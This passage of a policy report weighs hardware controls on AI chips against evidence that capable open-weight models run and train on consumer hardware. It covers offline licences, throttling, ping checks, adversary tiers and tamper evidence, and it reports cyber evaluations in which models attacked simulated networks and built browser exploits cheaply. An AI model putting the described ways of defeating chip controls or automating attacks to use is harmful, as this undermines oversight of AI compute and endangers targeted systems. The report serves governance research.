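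The technical objection is that a ping locates the signing key, which shows where the chip is only if the key is still inside it. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary who has the chip might extract the key. They propose identifying each processor by its small physical peculiarities, and their prototype re-identified processors with up to 100% accuracy. The tests covered only dozens of processors, and identifying millions would be much harder.

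### Chip licences

With a licence the signing runs in the other direction. The authority signs and the chip checks. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out a version that needs only new firmware:

1. The authority issues a licence, which is a signed message granting one particular chip a certain amount of use.
2. When the chip starts, or when it has used up its last allowance, it looks in its own permanent memory for a valid licence that it has not used before.
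3. It checks the signature and makes sure the allowance is sensible (a negative number, for instance, would not be).
4. It adds the allowance to its usage meter.
5. While the chip works, the meter counts down.

The meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a processor's operations. Every AI chip already tracks them, and most have several clocks, which the firmware can compare to catch tampering. Cycle counts don't show what the chip was computing, but the design is meant only to switch chips on or off. Counting cycles also avoids the need for a reliable date, which would require a protected clock that keeps running when the power is off.

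The scheme is called offline licensing because the chip does not have to be on the internet. An owner can load several licences in advance. In the RAND study's version, the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when they run out. An H100 at 1% would have a total processing performance of about 158, roughly a sixth of that of the Intel laptop chip that anyone can buy without a licence. A licence can withhold no more than the difference in performance between the licensed chip and the best unlicensed one, so losing the licence for an H100 is a severe penalty only because the chips on open sale are so much slower.

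Intel On Demand is the commercial precedent for chip licences. Intel sells server processors with some features switched off, and customers pay for a licence to turn them on. This shows that a large manufacturer can ship locked chips and manage signed permissions for them. But Intel's customers gain features by cooperating, whereas buyers under a regulatory licence would pay full price for a chip that stops working properly if a government withdraws its permission.

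Ansari regards the power to disable chips remotely as more a political problem than a technical one, since a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would hold that power over everyone else. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a defined group of governments. Ansari classes this proposal as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to basic questions such as what happens when a government does not respond.

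A licence that switches a chip from full speed to almost nothing is also crude. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and their colleagues at Princeton (2026) looked for ways to slow AI work by degrees while leaving the rest of the chip alone. They simulated Nvidia's A100, the data-centre chip before the H100, and restricted different parts of its memory system while it did typical language-model calculations.

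A language model first reads the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. Cutting the capacity of the chip's main shared cache (fast on-chip memory) to an eighth reduced reading performance by up to 80%, so reading took up to five times as long, but it made almost no difference to writing. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly reduced writing performance by 80% and barely affected reading. The four controls that the team selected needed fewer than about 10,000 extra flip-flops, the small circuits that each store one bit. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or well under a tenth of a millisecond.

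These are good results for a mechanism that reuses familiar parts of a processor, but the Princeton team does not address the hardest problems. It assumes that nobody can alter the circuitry on the chip, and treats detecting dangerous behaviour as a separate research question. Partial slowing also matters less for a single user. Zhang's figure of 17 tokens a second on an iPhone would fall to about 3.4 after a fivefold slowdown, which is slower than most people read but still usable.

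### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari reviewed the governance and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026, merged overlapping proposals, and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Ansari did not build or test any hardware.

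The right-hand column below adds what each mechanism needs in its surroundings.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records, and refusal of service | Currently deployable | A cloud provider |
| Identifying AI training from power and network patterns | Currently deployable where the operator cooperates | A data centre |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | A known address |
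| Location checks by software | Near-term | A connection and a secure key |
| Usage meters on the chip | Requires R&D | A new or altered chip |
| Off-switches in hardware | Requires R&D | A new chip |
| Joint approval by several governments | Speculative | A new chip and a treaty |

Every mechanism that works today relies on a data centre, a cloud company or an address to visit. Nobody has finished the mechanisms that could in principle work on a chip in someone's home. The working mechanisms also have limitations. For example, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work.

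Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the leading chip firms began now, this would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The concentration of chipmaking, which Ansari regards as temporary, may not last that long.

The researchers who know these mechanisms best have not tried to extend them to ordinary hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It recommends aiming the mechanisms at frontier developers, a handful of companies that each use something like 100,000 H100s or more, and leaving start-ups and academics alone. Part of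 the reasoning was that the models of the time gave malicious people only limited help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the concern was with what the next frontier models could do. That reasoning has held up less well than the rest of the report, because abilities that were at the frontier in 2024, when the best models were OpenAI's o1 and its contemporaries, have since moved into smaller models.

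### Who would attack the chips

Whether a mechanism is secure depends on who wants to defeat it. Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers.

Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for flaws in software. Signed firmware and a properly protected start-up process can stop most such attacks, and high-end chips already have both in some form. Well-resourced non-state groups, working from countries that tolerate them, could also attack the hardware itself, though only a limited number of chips at a time. States have specialised laboratories that could probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but they could not plausibly repeat the work on thousands of chips one by one. The larger danger from a state is therefore sabotage in the design or the factory that affects every chip produced.

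Researchers have broken commercial secure hardware with cheap equipment, so it would be unwise to assume that only states can manage it.

Ansari concludes that governance chips should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Someone could alter a tamper-evident chip, but only by leaving traces that an inspector could find later, such as a broken seal, a blown fuse or a chip missing from the register. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot physically prevent a country from diverting uranium, but it can make diversion hard to hide. Against firms and non-state groups, protection only needs to make cheating cost more than complying.

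This reasoning applies very well to large clusters but badly to single devices. Someone training a frontier model on smuggled chips has to defeat the protection on thousands of them, risking getting caught each time, while someone running one harmful model has to defeat it only once. Tamper evidence helps only if an inspector looks at the chip, and nobody inspects graphics cards in people's homes. Consumer devices of the same model are also practically identical, so a software flaw that one person publishes may work on millions of them.

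### Testing the designs on ordinary devices

For any of the mechanisms to work, a device needs an identity that outsiders can trust, a regular connection, a registered owner, a price high enough to absorb the extra cost, and a maker willing to build the mechanism in.

| | Data-centre AI chip | Gaming card | Phone | Offline embedded board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure identity | Yes | Partly | Yes | Sometimes |
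| Regular connection | Yes | Usually | Usually | No |
| Registered owner | Usually a company | No | Often a subscriber | No |
| Price | Tens of thousands of dollars | Hundreds of dollars to a few thousand | About a hundred dollars to well over a thousand | Tens of dollars to a few thousand |
| Willing maker | Increasingly | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The price of the data-centre chip comes from Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). A security feature that adds $50 to each unit would be negligible compared with that price, but it would nearly double the price of a $60 camera board.

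#### A gaming card

Gaming cards come closest to qualifying. Nvidia already signs their firmware, and they often share a design with data-centre chips, so the engineering would largely carry over. O'Gara and colleagues note that customers have bought gaming cards in bulk and linked them together to train AI, against Nvidia's terms of service. Nvidia has a commercial motive to add a mechanism that detected this, since it would help keep the markets for its cheap and expensive products separate. The company has restricted some of its gaming cards once before, by slowing their cryptocurrency mining.

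A meter that counts clock cycles cannot distinguish an evening of gaming from an evening of running a language model. Counting the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use would do little better, because many modern games use a neural network to sharpen the picture. A usage allowance would therefore have to be large enough for a keen gamer, and that would also be enough to run an open-weight model for several hours a day.

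A location check makes more sense for the RTX 4090 and other controlled cards, because a ping could help show whether they have gone somewhere that requires a licence. For the RTX 4070 Ti, there would usually be no restriction to enforce. Owners of either card can also play games offline, and if the check disabled cards that had no connection, they would stop working for many people with bad internet.

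#### A phone

Phones are the easiest consumer devices to identify. Many have a protected area for payment keys, and each has a unique number that it sends to the mobile network. IAPS gives this as an existing example of remote attestation, since operators can check the number against a list of stolen phones and refuse to connect any that are listed. But a blocked phone's processor still works, so the phone can run a model that its owner has already downloaded.

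Pings would locate phones poorly. A round trip over a mobile connection can easily take 40 milliseconds, which shows only that the phone is within 4,000 km. The phone's own positioning is far more precise, but IAPS advises against relying on self-reported locations of this sort. More fundamentally, phones are supposed to move, so they have no approved location to check against, as an H100 does when an export rule assigns it to a data centre in Johor.

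The makers have little reason to help. Apple advertises privacy as a reason to buy its phones, and a meter that reported how people used their processors would be hard to reconcile with that advertising.

#### An offline embedded board

A board inside a drone or a factory camera fails nearly every test. Some boards have protected keys, but the company that builds the product often has to switch the protection on. Ansari cites work in which automated tools rediscovered security flaws that experts once had to find by hand in the protected areas of small microcontrollers. The board may pass through several distributors before it is built into another product, and its final owner may not know it is there. If the board has no network connection, a landmark server cannot ping it.

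Of these mechanisms, a licence suits this board best, because offline licensing was meant for chips without a connection. An engineer could load a year of allowance at the factory. But a camera on a production line may run day and night for ten years, and someone would have to visit it with a new licence each time the old one ran out. Few customers would buy such a product if an ordinary one were available. A ten-year licence would avoid the visits but would provide no control, since a militia needs a drone's processor to work for perhaps half an hour.

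Many companies in many countries make such boards, so a rule that bound only Nvidia or a few other American firms would send buyers to other suppliers. The H100, by contrast, has few close substitutes.

#### What wide coverage would cost

If a government required location checks on 300 million consumer devices, the pings would cost little. One check a day for each device comes to about 3,500 a second, which a modest number of servers could handle. IAPS's figure of under $1 million would be too low, but probably not wildly so for the servers alone.

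The expense would come from following up the leads, which CSET assigns to physical inspectors. If 1% of the devices missed their checks each month because people had switched them off, sold them or broken them, investigators would have 3 million leads a month, or 36 million a year. At $100 each, a low figure for a home visit, the bill would be $3.6 billion a year. Two million data-centre chips with the same failure rate would produce 20,000 leads a month, many of them in the same few buildings.

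The 1% and the $100 are guesses. If both were ten times smaller, the cost would fall to $36 million a year, which a government could easily afford, but it would still have to question the owners of 3.6 million devices. CSET recommends that one body should know where each chip is meant to be. For consumer goods, that would mean registering every second-hand sale of a graphics card.

Any such requirement would apply only to new devices. On the timetable Aarne and colleagues give for data-centre chips, the cards and phones people buy between now and at least 2028 would have no mechanism and would keep running whatever models their owners had saved.

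## Measurements of AI models running and training on ordinary hardware

The size and speed of the models that a phone or gaming card can run depend mostly on how much memory the device has and how fast it can read that memory.

### The arithmetic of memory and speed

A machine can run a model at a useful speed only if the model's weights fit in its memory. The space they need is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

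Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, most often 4, with some loss of quality. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at 16 bits and 16 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, so it can hold the 4-bit version but not the original.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts because most 4-bit formats keep some weights at higher precision. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* gives a size of about 17 GB, or about five bits per parameter, for the 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 27 billion parameters.

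The card must also hold the context, a stored record of the conversation so far. The research institute Epoch AI allows 6.6 GB for a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for supporting software, which leaves room on an RTX 5090 for a model of about 40 billion parameters. But models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the context then takes 15 GB, and by the same calculation the largest model that fits has about 25 billion parameters.

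Speed follows from a second formula:

top speed in tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The processor has to use every active weight once to write a token. The weights are far too large for the small, fast memory on the chip, so the processor fetches them again for each token. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB a second, so it can write at most about 110 tokens a second with a 16 GB model.

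Most software stays below this ceiling for one user, though some programs can exceed it by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them all in one pass. For a one-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits on an iPhone 15 Pro, which reads about 51 GB a second, the formula predicts 25 tokens a second. Zhang's experiment with that setup reached 17, about two-thirds of the prediction. How fast a chip reads a long prompt depends more on how fast it does arithmetic.

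The largest open-weight models use a design called a mixture of experts, which activates only some of the weights for each token. They need enough memory to hold all the weights, but their speed depends on the active ones. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 550 GB, which would require 18 RTX 5090s, but the model reads only 27.5 GB per token.

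The same design helps small machines. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B has 35 billion parameters and, as its name indicates, activates 3 billion of them for each token. An ordinary laptop with enough memory could generate text with it faster than most people read.

| Model, stored at 4 bits | Machine | Memory for weights | Read per token | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | iPhone 15 Pro (8 GB, 51 GB a second) | 2 GB | 2 GB | 25 tokens a second |
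| 4 billion | Jetson Orin Nano Super board (8 GB, 102 GB a second) | 2 GB | 2 GB | 50 |
| 35 billion, 3 billion active | Laptop (32 GB, 100 GB a second) | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 65 |
| 32 billion | RTX 5090 (32 GB, 1,800 GB a second) | 16 GB | 16 GB | 110 |
| 1.1 trillion, 55 billion active | Two Apple Mac Studios (512 GB each, 819 GB a second) | 550 GB | 27.5 GB | 30 |

The two Mac Studios would run Ergo at a reasonable pace for one person. Shops sell them to consumers, but few households own even one with that much memory.

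### How far open models trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long it takes for models that run on a single gaming graphics card to match the abilities of the best models. It set a size limit for each generation of card (28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090) and collected the scores of the best open-weight models under that limit. It fitted one trend line to the record-setting small models and another to the record-setting models of any size, and averaged the time gap between the lines.

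The small models were 7.4 months behind on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and 7.3 months behind on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects. They were 6.3 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and 12.4 months behind on LM Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers users prefer.

The index includes the other two tests, so the three shorter lags are not independent evidence. The lag was longest on LM Arena, which ranks models by ordinary users' preferences, and this may mean that the small models were better at exams than at conversation. But the small models were improving faster there, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

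For its size limit, Epoch AI also counted only models whose weights fit entirely on the card, which disadvantages mixture-of-experts models. Owners can run larger models by keeping some weights in the computer's ordinary memory, or by quantizing below 4 bits, if they accept slower or worse answers.

The gap is shorter when open-weight models of any size are counted. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI took each day's best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The gap averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025. A tie within the margin of error counted as catching up, and when the researchers required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

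Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method and found a gap of about three months on 3 December. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only public models, and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

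The lag between closed and open-weight models has been longer for cyber skills. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

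The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier version, GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had five tries at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In the second, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

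AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so open models seem to be catching up on its tests. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and the simulated networks had no defenders. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track during a long task.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. It judged that the model probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American ones.

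| Measurement | Open-weight models covered | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Those that fit on one gaming card | Four general measures | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Any size | Combined index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Any size | Combined index | 3 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Any size | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
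| Barry, October 2026 | Any size | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

### A newer figure for one card, and one for a phone

Epoch AI's single-card figure is more than a year old, but a rough newer estimate is possible. Qwen 3.8 27B, which fits on one gaming card, came out in August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, got the same score. Qwen scored one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion.

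GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on AISI's short cyber tasks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that it passed GPT-5.2 on a set of coding and research tasks six months after GPT-5.2's release. If Qwen 3.8 27B was about as good as GLM-5.2 two months later, the best single-card model was six to eight months behind the frontier in August. This estimate is rough because it mixes different tests, but it falls within Epoch AI's old range.

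The estimate may well overstate the small model's ability. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, has since moved to a new version, and its *Qwen3.8 27B* reports a score of 20 for the model on that version. This is still well above the median of 11 for open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters.

Models that run on phones are further behind. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 E4B, a model of about 4 billion effective parameters meant for phones and laptops. By Google's figures, it scored about 59% on GPQA-Diamond and 69% on MMLU-Pro. In Epoch AI's data, the first frontier models to reach those scores came out in September 2024 and February 2024, respectively, so the phone-sized model was about a year and a half to two years behind on these tests. It would run at up to 25 tokens a second on a three-year-old iPhone.

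### Falling prices

Another way to track the spread of capabilities is to measure the price of a fixed level of performance. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. Using data from April 2024 to late 2025, they estimated how the resulting price changed over time among models with similar scores.

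The price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, counting the cost of the whole test. This measure matters because reasoning models are often cheap per token but use many more tokens. Earlier studies that measured the price per token found that prices fell by a factor of up to 1,000 a year for some levels of performance.

Part of the decline came from competition and better chips. Anyone can offer an open-weight model, so its price should be close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked only at open-weight models and adjusted for falling hardware prices, which left a roughly threefold improvement each year from better algorithms. If this continued for two years, a job that needs eight chips today would need about one, assuming its memory needs shrank as fast as its cost. The study did not measure memory needs.

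The rate at which prices fall depends heavily on how well a model scores. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The price of a new ability falls quickly at first and then more slowly. This fits the measurements above, in which an ability takes under a year to reach a gaming card and considerably longer to reach a phone. The evidence is thinnest for software engineering, where the study had only 19 models and its results are consistent with no decline.

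### What the lag leaves out

There are several reasons to doubt that a lag of a few months means anyone can soon have at home what only the leading laboratories have now.

#### Small models do better on tests than at work

Developers can train their models on problems very similar to those in public benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that this is more common among small open models, so their real lag is probably longer than benchmark scores suggest. In Epoch's data, Hunyuan 4B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond in August 2025, slightly above the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, against 77% for Claude. A model that had caught up in general would not have scored so much lower on the second test.

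Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, which developers cannot practise on. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. No model was reliably good enough. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

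Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose. Their firm still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis 2026) describes running Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters in a small software business. The models were useful enough that the graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis could not leave them unsupervised because they invented facts and got stuck in endless loops. These problems were worst in versions quantized to fit in a consumer card's memory. This is one person's account, but most benchmark scores don't reflect the effects of such quantization, since testing companies usually run models at higher precision.

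#### The largest open models have left the home

The four-month and three-month lags cover models of any size, and the best of these models no longer fit on consumer machines. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 would need about 380 GB of memory, or 12 RTX 5090s, and DeepSeek's 1.7-trillion-parameter model would need 850 GB.

People can still use these models by renting servers, often very cheaply. AISI paid roughly $85 for a single attempt at its simulated network attack with a closed Anthropic model, and estimates that an attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' prices. In another test, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

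Companies that rent out servers can support hardware governance by keeping records and refusing service, which Ansari rates among the few measures that work today. But there are many such companies in many countries, and none of them can withdraw the model, as a laboratory can when it keeps the weights private.

#### Long tasks need many tokens

A chat with a model uses perhaps a few thousand tokens. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, uses far more. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its network attack. Most of the tokens in such a run are usually text that the model rereads at each step, but if the model wrote only a tenth of the 100 million, an RTX 5090 at its theoretical top speed would need 25 hours for one attempt.

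Giving a model more tokens also makes it more capable. The Decoder reports a study in which GPT-5.3 Codex, given 2 million tokens, could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours. Given 10 million tokens, it could handle tasks that take a person 10.5 hours. A model running at home may therefore achieve less than the same model on a server, just because it is slower.

Qwen 3.8 27B uses a lot of tokens. Artificial Analysis counted 128 million output tokens when it ran its whole index on the model. One RTX 5090 running the tests one at a time would need about two weeks to generate that many. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, which took 21 minutes. The model generated over 22,000 tokens of reasoning and a drawing of about 3,000 tokens, at roughly 20 tokens a second. The long reasoning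 was partly due to a default setting that an owner can change.

Slow hardware protects much better against large-scale misuse than against a single determined person. Someone with one target can leave a machine running all weekend, but a criminal group that wants to attack a thousand companies at once needs a thousand times the computing power.

#### The frontier moves

A constant lag means that open models improve as fast as closed ones but never catch up. In May the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6, scored about 152. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174.

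Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap goes through cycles. A leading laboratory finds a new method, such as training models to reason before they answer, and jumps ahead, and then the others copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and report that the time open models take to catch up with the first closed model of each era has halved every time. Catching up took 8.5 months for reasoning models.

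For the current era of agents, the claim that the catch-up time halved depends on which closed model it is measured from. Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but passing GPT-5.2, which had scored higher on the same tests, took six months. Measured from GPT-5.2, the time fell by about 30%.

A steady lag may satisfy a government that wants to deny rivals the best models, but not one that worries about a fixed ability, such as writing working attacks on browsers. AISI treats the lag as a period in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to repair their systems before others have the same skills without safeguards. Simulations such as Puri's study of shrinking models and misuse address how much harm small models could do in the meantime.

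AISI warned in mid-2026 that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skills that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. By October, the open model GLM-5.3 was within two points of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber index and five points below Mythos Preview. On that evidence, open models took about half a year to make most of that jump, but models that can run on a gaming card had not yet done so.

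### Training across scattered machines

All these models were first trained in data centres. If people could train a strong model on machines spread around the world, a government could no longer find the training by looking for large buildings with large power supplies. Sastry and colleagues thought such distributed training infeasible in 2024, but the size of distributed runs has grown considerably since then.

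The main obstacle to training a model over the internet is communication between chips. In ordinary training, each chip works on different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then average their results before taking the next step, and a training run has many thousands of steps. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each set of changes is 40 GB at 32 bits per number. Chips in a data centre can exchange that in moments, but sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection takes more than five minutes.

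Google DeepMind's *DiLoCo* (2023) describes a way to train a model with less communication between groups of chips. Each group trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes in their weights and start again from the result. The copies diverge somewhat while they train separately, but in DeepMind's experiments with small models, the final quality was as good as with ordinary training, with 500 times less communication between groups.

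In late 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers on three continents. The computers exchanged their changes only once every 100 steps and rounded each number from 32 bits to 8, which together cut communication by a factor of 400. Each 10 GB exchange would take 80 seconds on the one-gigabit connection.

A larger run followed in March 2026 with Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers let anyone with suitable hardware join or leave during training. They reduced communication further by sending only the largest changes, at about 2 bits each. They trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and it does roughly as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

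The table's figures for the two scattered runs come from the rule of six operations per parameter per training token. The other figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Where it was trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s on three continents |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 5 × 10^23 | About 160 of Nvidia's B300 chips, over the internet |
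| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 6 × 10^24 | Data centre |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 7 × 10^25 | Data centre |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Data centre |

Training Covenant-72B took about a twelfth of the computation used for a leading open-weight model, a thousandth of that used for Grok 4, and a twentieth of the European threshold for systemic risk. The gap with frontier models may not be closing quickly. Between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the computation used in the largest training runs on scattered hardware grew eightfold in 16 months, or nearly fivefold a year, and frontier runs have grown at a similar rate for most of the past decade.

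#### The machines were not ordinary

The distributed training runs used little commodity hardware. INTELLECT-1 ran on H100s. Each participant in Covenant-72B supplied a server with eight B300s, data-centre AI chips two generations newer, and such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. US export controls cover both chips. The runs are therefore good evidence that training can be spread beyond a single building, but not that it can be done without controlled chips.

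Memory is the main reason training is harder than inference on ordinary hardware. During training, a chip has to hold the weights, their gradients and some running averages of past gradients, usually at higher precision than for inference. The weights of a 72-billion-parameter model alone take 144 GB at 16 bits, more than four times the memory of an RTX 5090.

A group of gaming cards can hold such a model if each card stores a few of its layers. But the cards then have to exchange results within every step, rather than once in a hundred steps, and the slowest connection delays the rest. In 2025 the startup Pluralis began a run of this type that was open to anyone with a graphics card of 16 GB or more, which is much closer to ordinary hardware. Its model has 7.5 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Covenant-72B.

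Slow uploads are a bigger obstacle to training large AI models on home computers than a lack of processing power. At 960 years for an RTX 4090 to do 10^25 operations, Grok 4's training would take 48,000 of these cards running for a year at full speed, or around 150,000 at a more realistic third of that speed. Gamers own far more cards than that. But many home connections upload at 50 megabits a second or less. At 50 megabits a second, uploading one update to a 72-billion-parameter model, at 8 bits per parameter, would take more than three hours.

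Prime Intellect later returned to a conventional set-up. It trained INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, on a single cluster of 512 H200s.

### Is AI just distributed computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to hardware governance on more general grounds. *It's just distributed computing* (2025) argues that what people call AI grew out of cheap computing devices, networks, digital data and software, and is not a separate technology that a government can isolate. These components are spread around the world and serve many other purposes, so a government wanting to control AI in general would have to control computing in general. Mueller would rather have regulators deal with particular uses where they do harm.

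The measurements in this section support much of the argument that cheap commodity hardware undermines hardware-based AI governance. A 27-billion-parameter model runs on a gaming graphics card, and a usage meter could not distinguish running the model from playing a game. AI is hard to separate from ordinary computing when the concern is misuse of small models, or devices with a camera and a narrow task.

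The argument that cheap commodity hardware undermines governance is much weaker for large-scale training, where computing power is concentrated. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Training Grok 4 took a thousand times as much computation as the largest model trained over the internet, a large enough difference for a regulator to treat the two as different activities, even though both consist of matrix multiplication.

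Scale matters for inference too, because a household can run a good model but a company that wants a million agents needs the chips that governments already watch. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model-generated text is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it is growing only three- to fourfold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that better chips and designs raised the capacity for running agents by 4.6 times over the past year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Those gains went mainly to data centres.

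Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins fold, passed 10^18 operations a second in 2020, more than any supercomputer of the time. A supporter of Mueller might cite it, but each volunteer's piece of the simulation is nearly independent of the others, so the computers rarely need to communicate.

Some newer training is easier than ordinary training to split among machines that don't communicate with each other. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and then learns from the attempts that succeeded. Producing the attempts is inference, which separate machines can do independently. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, this way in 2025. Contributors around the world generated attempts, and a central group of chips updated the weights. If developers come to use most of their computation to generate attempts,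 scattered machines could do a larger share of it. A 4-bit copy of a 32-billion-parameter model already fits on a gaming card.

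## Simulations and economic models of AI that needs little compute

A model that fits on a gaming graphics card matters to a regulator only if someone can use it to do real harm or gain a real advantage. Benchmark scores don't show whether that is possible, so researchers have tried to work it out with calculations. One study calculates the amount of computation behind known frauds and propaganda campaigns. Others model who gains as AI becomes cheaper to train and run.

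### The computing power behind a harmful campaign

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of the research organisation RAND estimated what one person would need to copy well-known deception campaigns using openly available models. Puri concluded that consumer hardware is enough for nearly all of them.

The study begins with the size of models. Puri downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and averaged each model's score over six tests. For each date, Puri took the models that had passed a given score by then and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year that seems to have ended around May 2025, when Puri gathered the data.

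This is weaker than saying that models in general shrank tenfold. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%, and the figure would also fall if people uploaded more small models. Puri accepts that developers may have tuned some models to the tests. Still, the downward trend agrees with measurements of lag and price on ordinary hardware.

Puri then chose four kinds of campaign, based on real cases, and set a range for the size of each.

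| Campaign | Real case | What the simulation had to produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
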